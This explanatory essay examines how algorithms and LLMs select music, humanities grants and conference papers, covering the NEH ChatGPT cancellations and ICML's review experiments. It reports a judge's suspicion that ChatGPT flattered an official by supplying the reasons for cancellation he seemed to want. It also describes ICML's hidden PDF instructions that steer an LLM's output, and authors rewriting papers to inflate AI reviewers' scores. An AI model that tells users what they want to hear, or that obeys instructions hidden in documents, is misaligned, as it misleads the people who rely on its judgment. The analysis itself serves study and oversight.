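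Even people who care about human origin are bad at detecting it, partly because they tend to assume that a person made whatever they like. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyzes a test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was human-made or AI-made. Participants thought their favorite picture was human-made 76.6% of the time, while other participants thought the same pictures were human-made 54.6% of the time. The pattern was about as strong for AI pictures as for human ones. Among those most hostile to AI art, 47% chose an AI picture as their favorite. Liking a picture may make people think that a person made it, or believing so may make them like it more, and the data can't separate the two. Either way, a magazine such as Extra Teeth, which refuses AI writing, can't treat its editors' admiration for a story as evidence that a person wrote it.

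## Where machines already select culture

An organization has enough reason to let a program select works when it has more candidates than its staff can handle and the program can sort them cheaply. It doesn't need proof that the program has taste. Machines therefore tend to do more of the selecting on platforms that have to arrange millions of works for each user than in places where a few editors choose a few works.

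| Stage | What the machine does | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| commissioning and publication | advises, by scoring proposals and manuscripts | which works to pay for |
| funding | advises, by classifying projects | who gets or keeps the money |
| distribution | advises playlist editors, then ranks songs itself | which new songs get an early push |
| discovery | decides what each person sees first | whether to play it, and what the program should aim for |

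The table shows who formally makes each decision. In practice, people may accept whatever the machine recommends, or may have decided before consulting it.

### Books and scripts

An editor who commissions a book pays for it before it exists, so a program can assess only the idea and the author's record. The Kickstarter experiment, in which an LLM ranked unfinished products from short summaries, suggests that software could help forecast demand at this stage, though it could not predict whether the author would write the book well.

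Tools for finished manuscripts, such as Trilogy's Manuscript AI, leave the decision to the editor, and publishers have been wary of them. Book publishing therefore seems to be one of the less automated stages, at least officially. But an editor or a film studio's script reader can paste a synopsis into a chatbot without telling anyone, and the rejected writer would have no way of finding out.

### Editors and algorithms on music platforms

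A streaming platform can carry almost any song because it isn't limited by shelf space, so a musician mainly needs the platform to show the song to listeners. Much of that exposure comes through playlists. Staff editors compile some of them, and programs compile others to suit each listener.

*First Week Is Editorial, Second Week Is Algorithmic* (Bonini and Gandini, 2019) uses interviews and participant observation, in which researchers join the activity they are studying, to examine the people who make these playlists. The title comes from a London music promoter. *The Curator* (Zinner, 2026), a short story that opens with a summary of the research, quotes the promoter as saying that Spotify depends heavily on its editors for a song's first week and that "the algorithms take the lead in week two."

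This order makes sense given how recommender systems learn. A new song has no listeners yet, so a program that predicts responses from past listening has little data to use. An editor can listen to the song and put it on a playlist anyway. Within days, the platform has data on who skipped it, who saved it and what else those people like, and the program can use this to pick the next listeners. If the editors pass over a song, it misses a place on the playlist, and the program also has less evidence that anybody would enjoy it.

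Inter Magazine's *Music Curators and Algorithms* cites a 2020 finding that a song in the top spot on New Music Friday, a popular Spotify playlist, gains about 14 million streams. Those streams would be worth about $42,000 at the rate of $3.02 per thousand given in *Spotify algorithmic vs editorial stream share*, a blog post by the company Dynamoi. For less prominent placements, the second stage, algorithmic recommendation, may matter more. The Dynamoi post contrasts an editorial spike of 50,000 streams with 10,000 algorithmic streams a month, which add up to 120,000 over a year.

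Editors also use data to make their own choices. Bonini and Gandini describe an editorial power "augmented" by algorithms, which they call "algo-torial". They argue that playlist editors have more power than earlier gatekeepers, such as radio programmers, because they have more data. *Playlists and the datafication of music formatting* agrees that human and machine selection are hard to separate in practice, even for playlists like RapCaviar that curators put together by hand. Unlike an album, which stays the same after its release, a playlist can keep changing as the platform responds to what listeners do.

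On the scale of delegation, the program advises in the first week and decides without review in the second, when no editor checks each song before the program plays it to a particular person. People at the platform still choose the program's goal, and that choice may matter more than any single playlist.

This process is still hard to observe from the inside. *Ethnographic research in the age of platforms* (2020) describes its fieldwork as a "defeat" because the researchers gained only partial access to the platforms. The promoter's account of Spotify also came from outside the company, and it dates from 2019.

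Spotify still employs music editors, and says their playlists give artists and fans "a common cultural reference point" now that algorithms have made listening so individual. In 2026, it planned to feature more of them in videos explaining why a song had resonated with them. Axios' *Spotify bets on taste as differentiator in the AI era* (2026) reports that the company also planned to collect more data on users' taste and personalize what they hear in real time. More personalization would work against the editors' playlists, which give listeners something in common only if they hear the same ones.

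### How much listening recommendations account for

Published estimates disagree about whether platforms choose most of what people hear. A marketing firm's analysis of 25.3 billion Spotify streams, reported by the music industry site Hypebot, found that users actively chose most of what they played, although the influence of algorithmic playlists had grown by 12% in twelve months. Dynamoi estimates that Spotify's programming chose about 60% of what people played, with algorithms accounting for 40% and editors for 20%. Its figures don't add up, because it also counts user playlists and blends as part of the 60%. Spotify's founder, Daniel Ek, once said that algorithms and curation teams together produced over 30% of consumption, according to Inter Magazine.

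The analysis of 25.3 billion streams is probably the best guide of the three, but none of them measures influence. Suppose a listener first hears a song on an algorithmic playlist, saves it, and plays it fifty times from her own library. A count by source shows one recommended stream and fifty that she chose, though she might never have heard the song without the recommendation. If the algorithm plays her favorite song when an album ends, that stream counts as recommended, though she might have chosen it anyway. A platform's recommendations could therefore account for a small share of streams and still have a large effect on what people like, or the reverse.

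### Whether recommendations narrow what a person hears

Algorithmic playlists seem to offer less local music than editorial ones. The University of Melbourne's *Is Spotify’s AI ‘killing’ Australian music* draws on 2.27 million tracks, 12,333 artists and 5,000 playlists from seven English-speaking countries in February 2025. AI-generated Australian playlists relied heavily on global listening patterns and were less likely than editorial playlists to include diverse or regional music. The researchers found the same reliance in Britain and concluded that the recommendations reinforced American dominance.

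Comparing playlists does not show whether an algorithm narrows what a person hears, because that depends on what she would have played without it. An Australian who switches from an editorial playlist to an algorithmic one may hear less Australian music, but someone who used to repeat the same three albums may hear a wider range of music. Comparing heavy users of recommendations with light users would not settle the question either, because people with narrow tastes may like recommendations most. To measure the effect, a platform would have to turn personalization off for a random group of listeners and compare what they played with what other listeners played.

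The answer can also depend on how variety is measured. Suppose a listener used to play ten artists a month, six of them Australian, and now plays thirty, of whom three are Australian. She hears three times as many artists, but the Australian share has fallen from 60% to 10%. Both the platform's claim that it had widened her listening and an Australian musician's complaint that it had narrowed it would be true.

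### Asking a chatbot instead

A chatbot can take over more of the search than a playlist does. A reader who asks for a novel like the last one she loved may get three titles instead of a page of forty. She makes the final choice and can reject all three, but the chatbot has already filtered out nearly all of literature without showing her what it passed over.

In return, she can tell a chatbot in one sentence that she is tired of detective stories, which a recommender system would have to infer from her behavior. As in the experiment with online tasks, a short description can reveal a dislike that her past choices might not.

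Chatbots also sometimes recommend things that do not exist, which a program ranking a catalog cannot do. A reader will probably discover that a novel is imaginary when she tries to buy it. An invented detail in a news summary is harder to catch, because someone who asked for a summary may never open the article.

### The humanities grants case

Playlists and chatbots select what to put in front of people. In 2025, US officials used ChatGPT while deciding which humanities grants to cancel. The grant holders sued, and the court record shows in unusual detail how the selection worked. The fullest account is in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* by Colleen McMahon (2026), the federal judge in New York who decided the case.

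The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the government agency that awarded the grants, normally selects projects slowly. Experts review each proposal, staff make recommendations, and a council that includes 26 private citizens advises the agency's chair, who decides. Chairs have followed the council's advice more than 90% of the time. Adam Wolfson, a senior official, could recall only a couple of terminated grants in about two decades, and in the examples he gave, the grantees had not complied with the terms.

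In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded under President Biden and rated each one's connection to DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. In March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh took over the review. They worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had created to cut spending. Both were in their twenties, and neither had administered grants or reviewed humanities projects for merit. Before their first meeting with the agency's leaders, Fox had searched grant descriptions for terms such as "tribal", "equality" and "melting pot", and made lists called "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

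Fox then gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant that staff had marked "not applicable" and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and include an explanation, all in fewer than 120 characters. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs, says he submitted 1,162 descriptions. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications.

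The words "at all" made the test very easy to meet, since most work in the humanities has some connection with culture, identity or public access. ChatGPT flagged the restoration of the oldest building in Albany, New York, because the work would celebrate Dutch colonial culture. It also flagged a scholarly edition of Roman laws and a project to digitize old tapes of the Boston Pops orchestra. In *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's HVAC*, Rogelberg (2026) reports that ChatGPT flagged a North Carolina museum's new heating and cooling system as well, on the grounds that better preservation would help "diverse audiences" see the collection. It flagged only two of the eleven grants for such equipment, which suggests its answers depended on small differences in how the descriptions were written.

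McMahon suspects that ChatGPT inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. That is possible, but the wording of the question could explain many of the answers by itself. Fox could have checked by asking the same question about projects DOGE did not want to cancel. If ChatGPT had also found a connection to DEI in the papers of George Washington, a yes would have been weak evidence that a project had much to do with DEI.

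McMahon counts 1,057 grants that DOGE identified as related to DEI and terminated on that basis alone. Rogelberg reports the same number as the total that ChatGPT flagged out of 1,163, which would be 91%. ChatGPT's true rate is less certain, because the court found that Fox merged its answers with the staff's ratings to make the final lists, and ACLS says Fox marked every grant the staff had flagged as involving DEI. The American Historical Association (2026), another plaintiff, had said instead that ChatGPT's list replaced the staff's.

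Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chair, tried to save some of the projects. On April 1, 2025, he wrote to Fox that many of them were "harmless when it comes to promoting DEI", but added that "it's your decision". McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had written the explanations he was disputing. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff then drafted the termination notices, typed McDonald's signature and sent them from an address outside the agency.

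On May 7, 2026, McMahon ruled that the terminations were unlawful. She found that they violated the First Amendment by punishing grantees for their viewpoints, that they violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. She permanently barred the government from enforcing the terminations, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

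The agency has begun to restore the grants. The National Endowment for the Humanities' *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for Reinstated Awards* (2026) gave recipients until November 30 to respond and extended their deadlines, but offered no additional money. Some losses therefore remain, because several scholars had arranged leave from their jobs to do the work. The government appealed on July 6. In an August 5 order, McMahon reserved 2.5% of the grant money for possible lawyers' fees. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in late August.

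### Whether ChatGPT judged the grants or gave cover

For any single grant, ChatGPT's answer that it related to DEI appears to have been decisive. Cavanaugh agreed in testimony that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list of grants to keep. The government could not identify any case in which Fox had read one of ChatGPT's explanations, disagreed with it and spared the grant.

However, a "no" from ChatGPT gave a grant hardly any protection. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared about 40 grants awarded under Biden, so it marked roughly 97% for cancellation. About 420 of the listed grants were not among the 1,057 it terminated for a connection to DEI. Even if ChatGPT had answered "no" every time, most of the projects would probably have lost their funding.

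The officials' own statements support the same conclusion. McDonald testified that the aim was to start with "a clean slate". On the day of the first meeting, Cavanaugh sent him a list of 1,295 grants from the Biden years, with about $322 million that the government could "presumably" claw back. Fox testified that his second review was meant to find more grants to terminate. He also defended some of the results as his own view. For example, he said a documentary on Jewish women's slave labor during the Holocaust was "inherently related to DEI".

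ChatGPT therefore seems mostly to have supplied reasons for a decision that people had already made. It did not compare the projects, and nobody asked it which were worth funding. It may still have affected the outcome by making the reasons so quick to produce. At half an hour each, reading 1,162 applications would take one person more than 14 working weeks. DOGE took about three weeks from the first meeting to the terminations, and produced a spreadsheet in which each project appeared to have been considered individually.

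The government argued in court that any viewpoint discrimination came from ChatGPT. McMahon answered that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument", since DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. Weizenbaum had worried that nobody could challenge a machine's decision once no human was responsible for it. McMahon had little trouble finding the people responsible, but only after she had ordered the government to produce the evidence. Its first version of the record contained 27 documents and nothing about AI. It later produced about 3,700 more, including the material on ChatGPT. Without the lawsuit, a grantee who wanted to know why her project had lost its funding would have had only a form letter, and the version dated April 1 mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT.

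## Where machines already judge research papers

When a journal rejects a paper, the researchers usually get more explanation than the humanities grantees got in their form letters. Before publishing a paper, a journal or conference normally asks a few independent experts to read the draft and report on it. This process, called peer review, helps the researchers improve the paper and helps an editor decide whether to publish it. Most reviewers are unpaid, and many are graduate students or junior academics, as Verma notes in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (2026).

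Reviewers now use LLMs for some of their reviewing, sometimes with the conference organizers' approval but often without it. The best evidence comes from computer science, where the leading conferences review full papers, as journals do in other fields. Several of these conferences have published their reviews or run experiments on their reviewers.

### More papers than reviewers can handle

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). The main track alone needed 90,822 reviews in 2026, or about five from each reviewer. ICML requires each submission's authors to nominate one of themselves as a reviewer, so the reviewer pool grows with the number of papers but also takes in less experienced people.

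Human reviewers were inconsistent before this growth. NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, has twice had a second group of reviewers judge some of its papers. Baumann, Pei and colleagues report in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) that a different group of reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. If a conference accepted a quarter of its papers by lottery, a second lottery would reject about three quarters of those accepted by the first. The reviewers' disagreement was therefore only about a third lower than chance would produce.

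Georgantas (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, summarizes the NeurIPS experiments as showing that reviewers are good at rejecting weak papers but poor at ranking strong ones. Baumann and colleagues add that, among accepted papers, reviewers' scores did not correlate with later citations.

Some disagreement between reviewers is useful, though. One may notice a flawed statistical test and another a missing comparison, and an editor would like to know about both. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) cites research in which two reviewers of the same paper usually had no criticism in common.

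### An AI review for every paper at AAAI

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) openly tried delegating some peer review to AI for its 2026 annual conference. Submissions doubled to more than 30,000, and the organizers recruited a committee of over 28,000 people, nearly three times as many as the year before. They also gave each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review one clearly labeled AI review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system wrote all of these reviews in less than a day, for less than a dollar each.

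The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check calculations, and it could search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, checked the draft for claims the paper did not support, and revised it. Another program checked the finished reviews for problems, such as revealing the authors' identities, and a person inspected the most serious warnings.

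The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and didn't replace any human reviewers. The AI therefore had a smaller role than the advising one in the slush-pile example. The organizers delegated the search for strengths and weaknesses to AI, but people still decided how much each one mattered.

Authors and committee members could rate both kinds of review by scoring their agreement with statements from −2 to 2. Across 5,834 responses, they rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria. The largest leads were for identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). On the other three criteria, respondents rated the AI reviews worse. They thought these reviews were more likely to overemphasize minor issues, contain technical errors and make unhelpful suggestions.

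Committee members saw the AI and human reviews as complementary. About 47% agreed that the AI had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

The large number of responses makes the ratings look like stronger evidence than they are. Taking part was voluntary, everyone knew which review came from the AI, and authors were more favorable to it than the committee was. A long review with many specific suggestions can also seem thorough to someone who has not checked whether the suggestions are right.

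*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) avoided some of these problems. It used 124 papers from a Harvard service that pays outside experts for detailed reviews of drafts before journal submission. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared the reviews in pairs and strongly preferred Claude's, which could partly reflect a bias toward AI prose. But *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that three former journal editors, who did not know that either review came from an AI, also preferred Claude's in 26 of 30 judgments. Claude's reviews made incorrect claims about a third as often as the experts' did.

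The editors compared reviews of only ten papers, and King and Worthington did not measure whether either kind of review led to better revisions. Other comparisons have had mixed results. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes research on 119 manuscripts at the medical journal BMJ Open, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did.

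Turner also points out that the Harvard experiment covers only one of peer review's two jobs. The service tells its reviewers to help the author and not to concentrate on whether the paper suits a particular journal. An AI could list a paper's faults very well but still be poor at judging whether the paper deserves one of a journal's few places despite them.

### AI reviews that nobody announced

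At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), reviewers delegated less openly. Baumann and colleagues analyzed all 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to the 2026 conference. Software from Pangram, a company that detects AI text, had classified 15,899 of them, or 21%, as fully AI-generated. ICLR allowed reviewers to use LLMs in writing, so these reviews did not necessarily break its rules, but authors had no reliable way to know whether a person or an AI had judged their paper.

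The 21% is an estimate. Baumann and colleagues found 58 reviews that authors had publicly alleged were AI-generated, sometimes because the reviews cited papers that did not exist. Pangram had flagged 50 of the 58, which suggests that the software catches blatant cases. It also flagged almost none of the ICLR reviews from before ChatGPT existed.

However, a detector can't show whether an LLM formed the opinion or only corrected the English. Gusev had an LLM polish human reviews without changing their points, and a different detector flagged 39.5% of the polished reviews. The same uncertainty applies to journal figures. The newsletter Scalene reports that nearly 40% of reviews at the management journal Organization Science now contain some AI-generated text, and that reviews that appear part human and part AI are increasing fastest.

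ICML tried to separate help with reading and writing from help with judging. It had banned LLMs from reviewing in 2025, but its organizers then surveyed past reviewers and found them divided. About 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred limited use. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, therefore announced two policies for 2026:

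| Policy | Allowed | Prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| conservative | no LLM use | any use in reviewing |
| permissive | understanding the paper and related work, polishing the reviewer's own text | assessing the paper, finding its strengths or weaknesses, suggesting points or questions, outlining or writing the review |

Authors could require the conservative policy, and reviewers said which policy they would accept. Neither policy let reviewers delegate judging a paper to an LLM.

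To catch violations, the organizers hid instructions in each paper's PDF, where an LLM would read them but a person would not see them. The instructions told the LLM to include two phrases in its review, drawn at random for that paper from a list of 170,000. The chance that a reviewer would use both by accident was less than one in ten billion. A person also checked every match.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this caught 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use LLMs. Of these reviewers, 398 were reviewing in return for having their own papers considered. Because they had broken the agreement, ICML rejected the 497 papers linked to them, about 2% of all submissions, without finishing the review process. The papers' merits played no part, and the organizers said they were not judging the quality of the flagged reviews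 either.

The method could catch only careless reviewers who gave an LLM the whole PDF and copied its answer. A reviewer who put the LLM's main points in her own words would escape detection. The 795 reviews were about 1.5% of those under the conservative policy, but later evidence suggests that many more reviewers broke the rule.

### The ICML experiment

The two policies also let Kim and colleagues work with the organizers to test whether allowing limited use of LLMs changed the reviews or the decisions. They randomized both papers and reviewers.

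The experiment used 16,877 papers whose authors had said they would accept either policy. It moved a random 10% of them to the conservative policy, so that only reviewers who had agreed not to use LLMs could review them. The others stayed under the permissive policy, although some of their reviewers were working under the conservative one.

| Average result for a paper | Conservative policy | Permissive policy |
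|---|---|---|
| accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| reviewer's confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| length of review, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |

The policy made almost no difference to decisions, scores or confidence. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer. Area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee the reviewers and recommend decisions, rated them 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. About half of that difference disappeared after Kim and colleagues adjusted for length, so the chairs may partly have been rewarding longer reviews.

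The second comparison covered reviewers who had said they would accept either policy and were randomly assigned to one. Each of 940 papers had at least one reviewer from each group, so differences between papers could not explain a gap in scores. The two groups' average scores on these papers differed by 0.002 points. Reviewers under the permissive policy wrote about 5.5% more, but the chairs did not rate their reviews any higher.

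Many reviewers did not follow their policy on LLM use. In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of reviewers under the conservative policy admitted using an LLM. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% admitted at least one prohibited use. For example, 24.2% had used an LLM to brainstorm feedback or questions, and 14.8% had asked it for the paper's strengths or weaknesses. Reviewers often blamed their workload or said they were unsure what was allowed.

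The true rates could be higher or lower because only about 7% of reviewers answered, those whom ICML had caught could not take part, and reviewers with the top award for good reviewing were overrepresented. Pangram's software classified 48.2% of sampled reviews from the randomized reviewers as human-written under the conservative policy, which banned LLMs completely, and 35.4% under the permissive one. If that is right, about half of the reviews written under the ban involved an LLM.

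Kim and colleagues argue that noncompliance can't fully explain the result, because the policy did change how much reviewers used LLMs. But if the policy changed only a small share of reviews, even a large effect on those reviews would shift the average only slightly. By Pangram's figures, the permissive policy added LLM text to about 13 in every 100 reviews. The second comparison can't rule out an average difference of up to 0.07 points in either direction across all reviews. If the whole difference came from those 13, using an LLM could have moved their scores by more than half a point. That would be a big effect, since papers' average scores typically lie about 0.7 points from the overall mean.

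In the survey, 91.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy said they used an LLM, 69 percentage points more than under the conservative policy. With those figures, the same calculation allows a change of only about 0.1 points. How large an effect the experiment can rule out therefore depends on whether the detector or the reviewers' own reports are more accurate.

Perfect compliance would have removed this problem, but the experiment still would not have tested delegated judgment, because both policies prohibited it. It would have compared reviewers who worked alone with reviewers who used an LLM to understand a paper and polish their prose. Ideally, such help would make little difference to scores. The result can't show what would happen if ICML asked an LLM which papers to accept.

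The experiment also did not control area chairs' use of LLMs. ICML gave them no specific guidance, and 75 of the 160 who answered the survey had used an LLM. Among those who described how, nearly half had used it to combine the reviewers' opinions. A chair who asks an LLM to summarize four reviews lets it influence which objections receive attention, even if people wrote every review.

NeurIPS's 2026 experiment avoids some of these difficulties. Reviewers either work alone, use an LLM freely, or use one with more structured guidance, and the conference's interface records everything they ask the LLM. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which method produced them. The records can show whether a reviewer asked for an explanation or a verdict, but not whether someone in the unassisted group used a chatbot outside the interface.

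### How AI reviews differ from human ones

Baumann and colleagues had AI agents review 60 papers from ICLR 2026. They then measured how similar the reviews were in wording and meaning, using a program that converts each text into a list of numbers. On a scale where 1 is a complete match, AI reviews of the same paper scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.81 for human reviews.

The AI reviews were also more alike across different papers. Their similarity score was 0.65 for GPT-5.1 and 0.55 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 0.47 for human reviews. One reason is that the agents asked questions that would fit almost any paper. "How does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while no phrase of this kind appeared in the human reviews of more than 1%. In the reviews that ICLR actually received, the difference was much smaller, 0.49 compared with 0.47.

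Two reviews can use similar wording without making the same criticisms, so Gusev had an LLM list the problems that each review raised and match those that were the same. If one review raises five problems, another raises eight, and they share one, the overlap is one fifth of the shorter list, or 20%. The average overlap between reviews of the same paper rose from 12.0% for ICLR 2026 to 21.3% for ICLR 2027. A paper's third review raised an average of 5.5 problems that the first two had not, down from 6.1.

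Two reviews of the same paper overlapped more when a detector had flagged both as AI-written than when it had flagged neither. Rewriting human reviews in an LLM's style raised their overlap by less than one percentage point, so style explains only part of that gap. But overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Either some reviewers used LLMs undetected, or something else was making reviews more alike.

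Greater agreement among reviewers can sometimes help, since two reviewers who find the same fatal flaw give the editor more reason to trust them. But the editor learns less from three similar reviews than from three different ones, and authors receive fewer suggestions.

Authors can also raise an AI's scores without doing any more research. Baumann and colleagues gave an LLM the text of each of the 60 papers, together with an AI review of it, and asked it to rewrite the paper. The LLM ran no new experiments, and each rewrite cost about 25 cents. Across several reviewing models, rewriting models and prompts, the AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale.

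The rewrites added cautious words such as "may" and emphatic ones such as "robust". Some also added interpretations that the results did not support. Human reviewers might also give a clearer paper a higher score, so the rise is not entirely error. Still, it resembles the example of authors who revise their manuscripts to suit a scoring program, except that authors no longer have to work out what the program scores highly.

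Baumann and colleagues also tested how well the scores in human and AI reviews at ICLR predicted which papers the conference accepted. They used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. On 8,015 papers with at least one human review and one AI review, the AUC was 0.822 for human scores and 0.710 for AI scores.

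Averaging probably caused part of this gap, because the mean of several scores is steadier than a single score. On the 1,850 papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the figures were much closer, at 0.798 and 0.751.

A bigger problem is that people decided which papers to accept, and they had read these reviews. If an area chair gave less weight to reviews that sounded like ChatGPT, those reviews' scores would predict the decision less well even if they were right about the papers. The AUC therefore measures how closely a review agreed with the committee. NeurIPS committees disagreed with each other so often that even a perfect judge of papers would have had an AUC well below 1.

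Georgantas tested AI scores that the committee had not seen. AIPR, a commercial reviewing platform, scored 300 papers from ICLR 2026 and achieved an AUC of 0.82. With a stronger model, it reached 0.87 on 100 of those papers. These figures are not directly comparable with Baumann's, because the sample contained far more outstanding papers than a typical batch of submissions, making it easier to tell accepted papers from rejected ones. But they suggest that LLMs can score papers better than the weak scores in reviewers' AI-written reviews indicate. A model asked for one careful score may do better than a hurried reviewer using a chatbot, and the reviewer may also have chosen the score herself.

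### Screening papers before review

A score that predicts rejection can be used for triage, or sorting submissions before experts read them. ICLR used LLMs to screen papers before review in 2026, according to Baumann and colleagues. The journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research has used LLMs to look for flaws, according to Kim and colleagues. Among funders, MIT Solve's screening of applications from social ventures is a documented case. Other funders and journals have restricted undisclosed AI reviewing, as Georgantas notes. Conferences rarely announce what they have automated, and if the same is true of journals and funders, the known cases are weak evidence of how common triage is.

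Georgantas argues only that AIPR can flag weak papers for a second look. Half the papers in the sample of 300 had been rejected, but 90% of the lowest-scoring fifth had been rejected. At ICLR's actual acceptance rate, that second figure would be about 96%. Out of 10,000 submissions, AIPR would flag 2,000, and the conference would have accepted about 86 of those.

As with the slush pile, how much harm these errors do depends on whether anyone looks at the rejected papers. An editor who rejected all 2,000 without reading them would save a fifth of the reviewing work and lose all 86. Human reviewers would also have rejected many of the 86 on another day, but only after reading them.

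A score also reflects choices about what matters. AIPR's overall score is a weighted average, with novelty and applicability together making up about 70% and rigor about 17%. A journal that publishes careful replications would presumably want different weights. In Georgantas's test, a one-paragraph prompt that set no weights did nearly as well as the full system (AUC 0.80 versus 0.87), and the difference could have been due to chance.

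Authors will respond to AI review tools even if the tools only inform human reviewers. The blog post *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) argues that reporting which checks a paper has passed encourages more work of the kind that passes them. Researchers may then put more effort into showing that their methods are rigorous and less into theory or exploration.

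King and Worthington suggest making some of this adjustment open. A journal could publish an official prompt and require authors to submit the resulting AI review with their paper, along with a letter explaining where they disagree with it. As Turner describes the plan, the editor would also read a second AI review, generated with a private prompt, and call in human reviewers for hard cases. The private prompt would make it harder to tailor a paper to the journal's system, but it might not be enough, because the rewrites in Baumann's experiment raised scores from models by two different companies.

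## What happens when many people rely on the same selector

A researcher can send a rejected paper to another journal. Human reviewers disagree so often that a good paper may well succeed on its second or third try. If every journal used the same program, the paper would get the same score each time.

### How shared mistakes add up

Suppose ten publishers each miss a good but unusual novel 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about 6 in a million. If all ten follow one program that misses such novels just as often, the chance is 30%. This is the central worry about algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms.

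The author would get seven offers on average from the ten publishers whether they judged independently or shared a program, but with a shared program she would get either ten or none. A shared program also makes a bad novel less likely to be published. If each publisher has a 10% chance of accepting a particular bad novel, the chance that at least one of the ten accepts it is 65% if they judge independently and 10% if they share a program. This protection matters less for novels, which readers can ignore, than for bridge designs.

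Real gatekeepers fall between these extremes because they share some blind spots. Suppose a fifth of good unusual novels have no plot, and each publisher misses 90% of those but only 15% of the rest. Each publisher still misses 30% of the novels, but about 7% are now missed by all ten, and nearly all of those are plotless.

Using different LLMs does not make their mistakes independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 LLMs on multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this similarity may come from wrong answers that are nearly right, which any good model could easily choose.

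Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers each picked a quarter at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the employers used a variety of LLMs, about 20% got none. Presumably some of those applicants suited none of the jobs, so not all of them were rejected by mistake.

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) looked for the source of such agreement. They tested ten LLMs on simulated hiring decisions before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give better answers. Post-training raised the share of applicants whom all the models passed over from 5.6% to 17.3%. Much of the new agreement probably came from relevant traits, such as skills and degree subjects. But eight of the ten models also shifted against older applicants,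 so post-training seems to have spread age prejudice as well as improving the models' judgment.

### Kleinberg and Raghavan's model

A shared program can do harm even when it is more accurate than the people it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) shows this with a model of two firms that each hire one person. The model applies equally to two publishers that each want one novel.

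Every novel has a true value that is the same for both publishers, but neither knows it. Each publisher ranks the novels using either its own editor or a program. The two editors make independent mistakes. The program is more accurate than either editor, but it gives both publishers the same ranking. The publishers then choose in a random order, each taking its highest-ranked novel that is still available.

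Suppose there are three novels, worth $200,000, $100,000 and nothing. One of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, the Mallows model, makes a ranking less likely the more pairs it puts in the wrong order. Let each wrong pair multiply an editor's probability of producing a ranking by 0.5, and the program's by 0.46. The editor then puts the best novel first 57% of the time and the program 60% of the time. A publisher's average earnings, in thousands of dollars, are:

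| | Rival uses its editor | Rival uses the program |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher uses its editor | 124.1 | 122.9 |
| Publisher uses the program | 127.7 | 123.6 |

A publisher earns more with the program whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then earns 123.6, instead of the 124.1 each would have earned if both had kept their editors.

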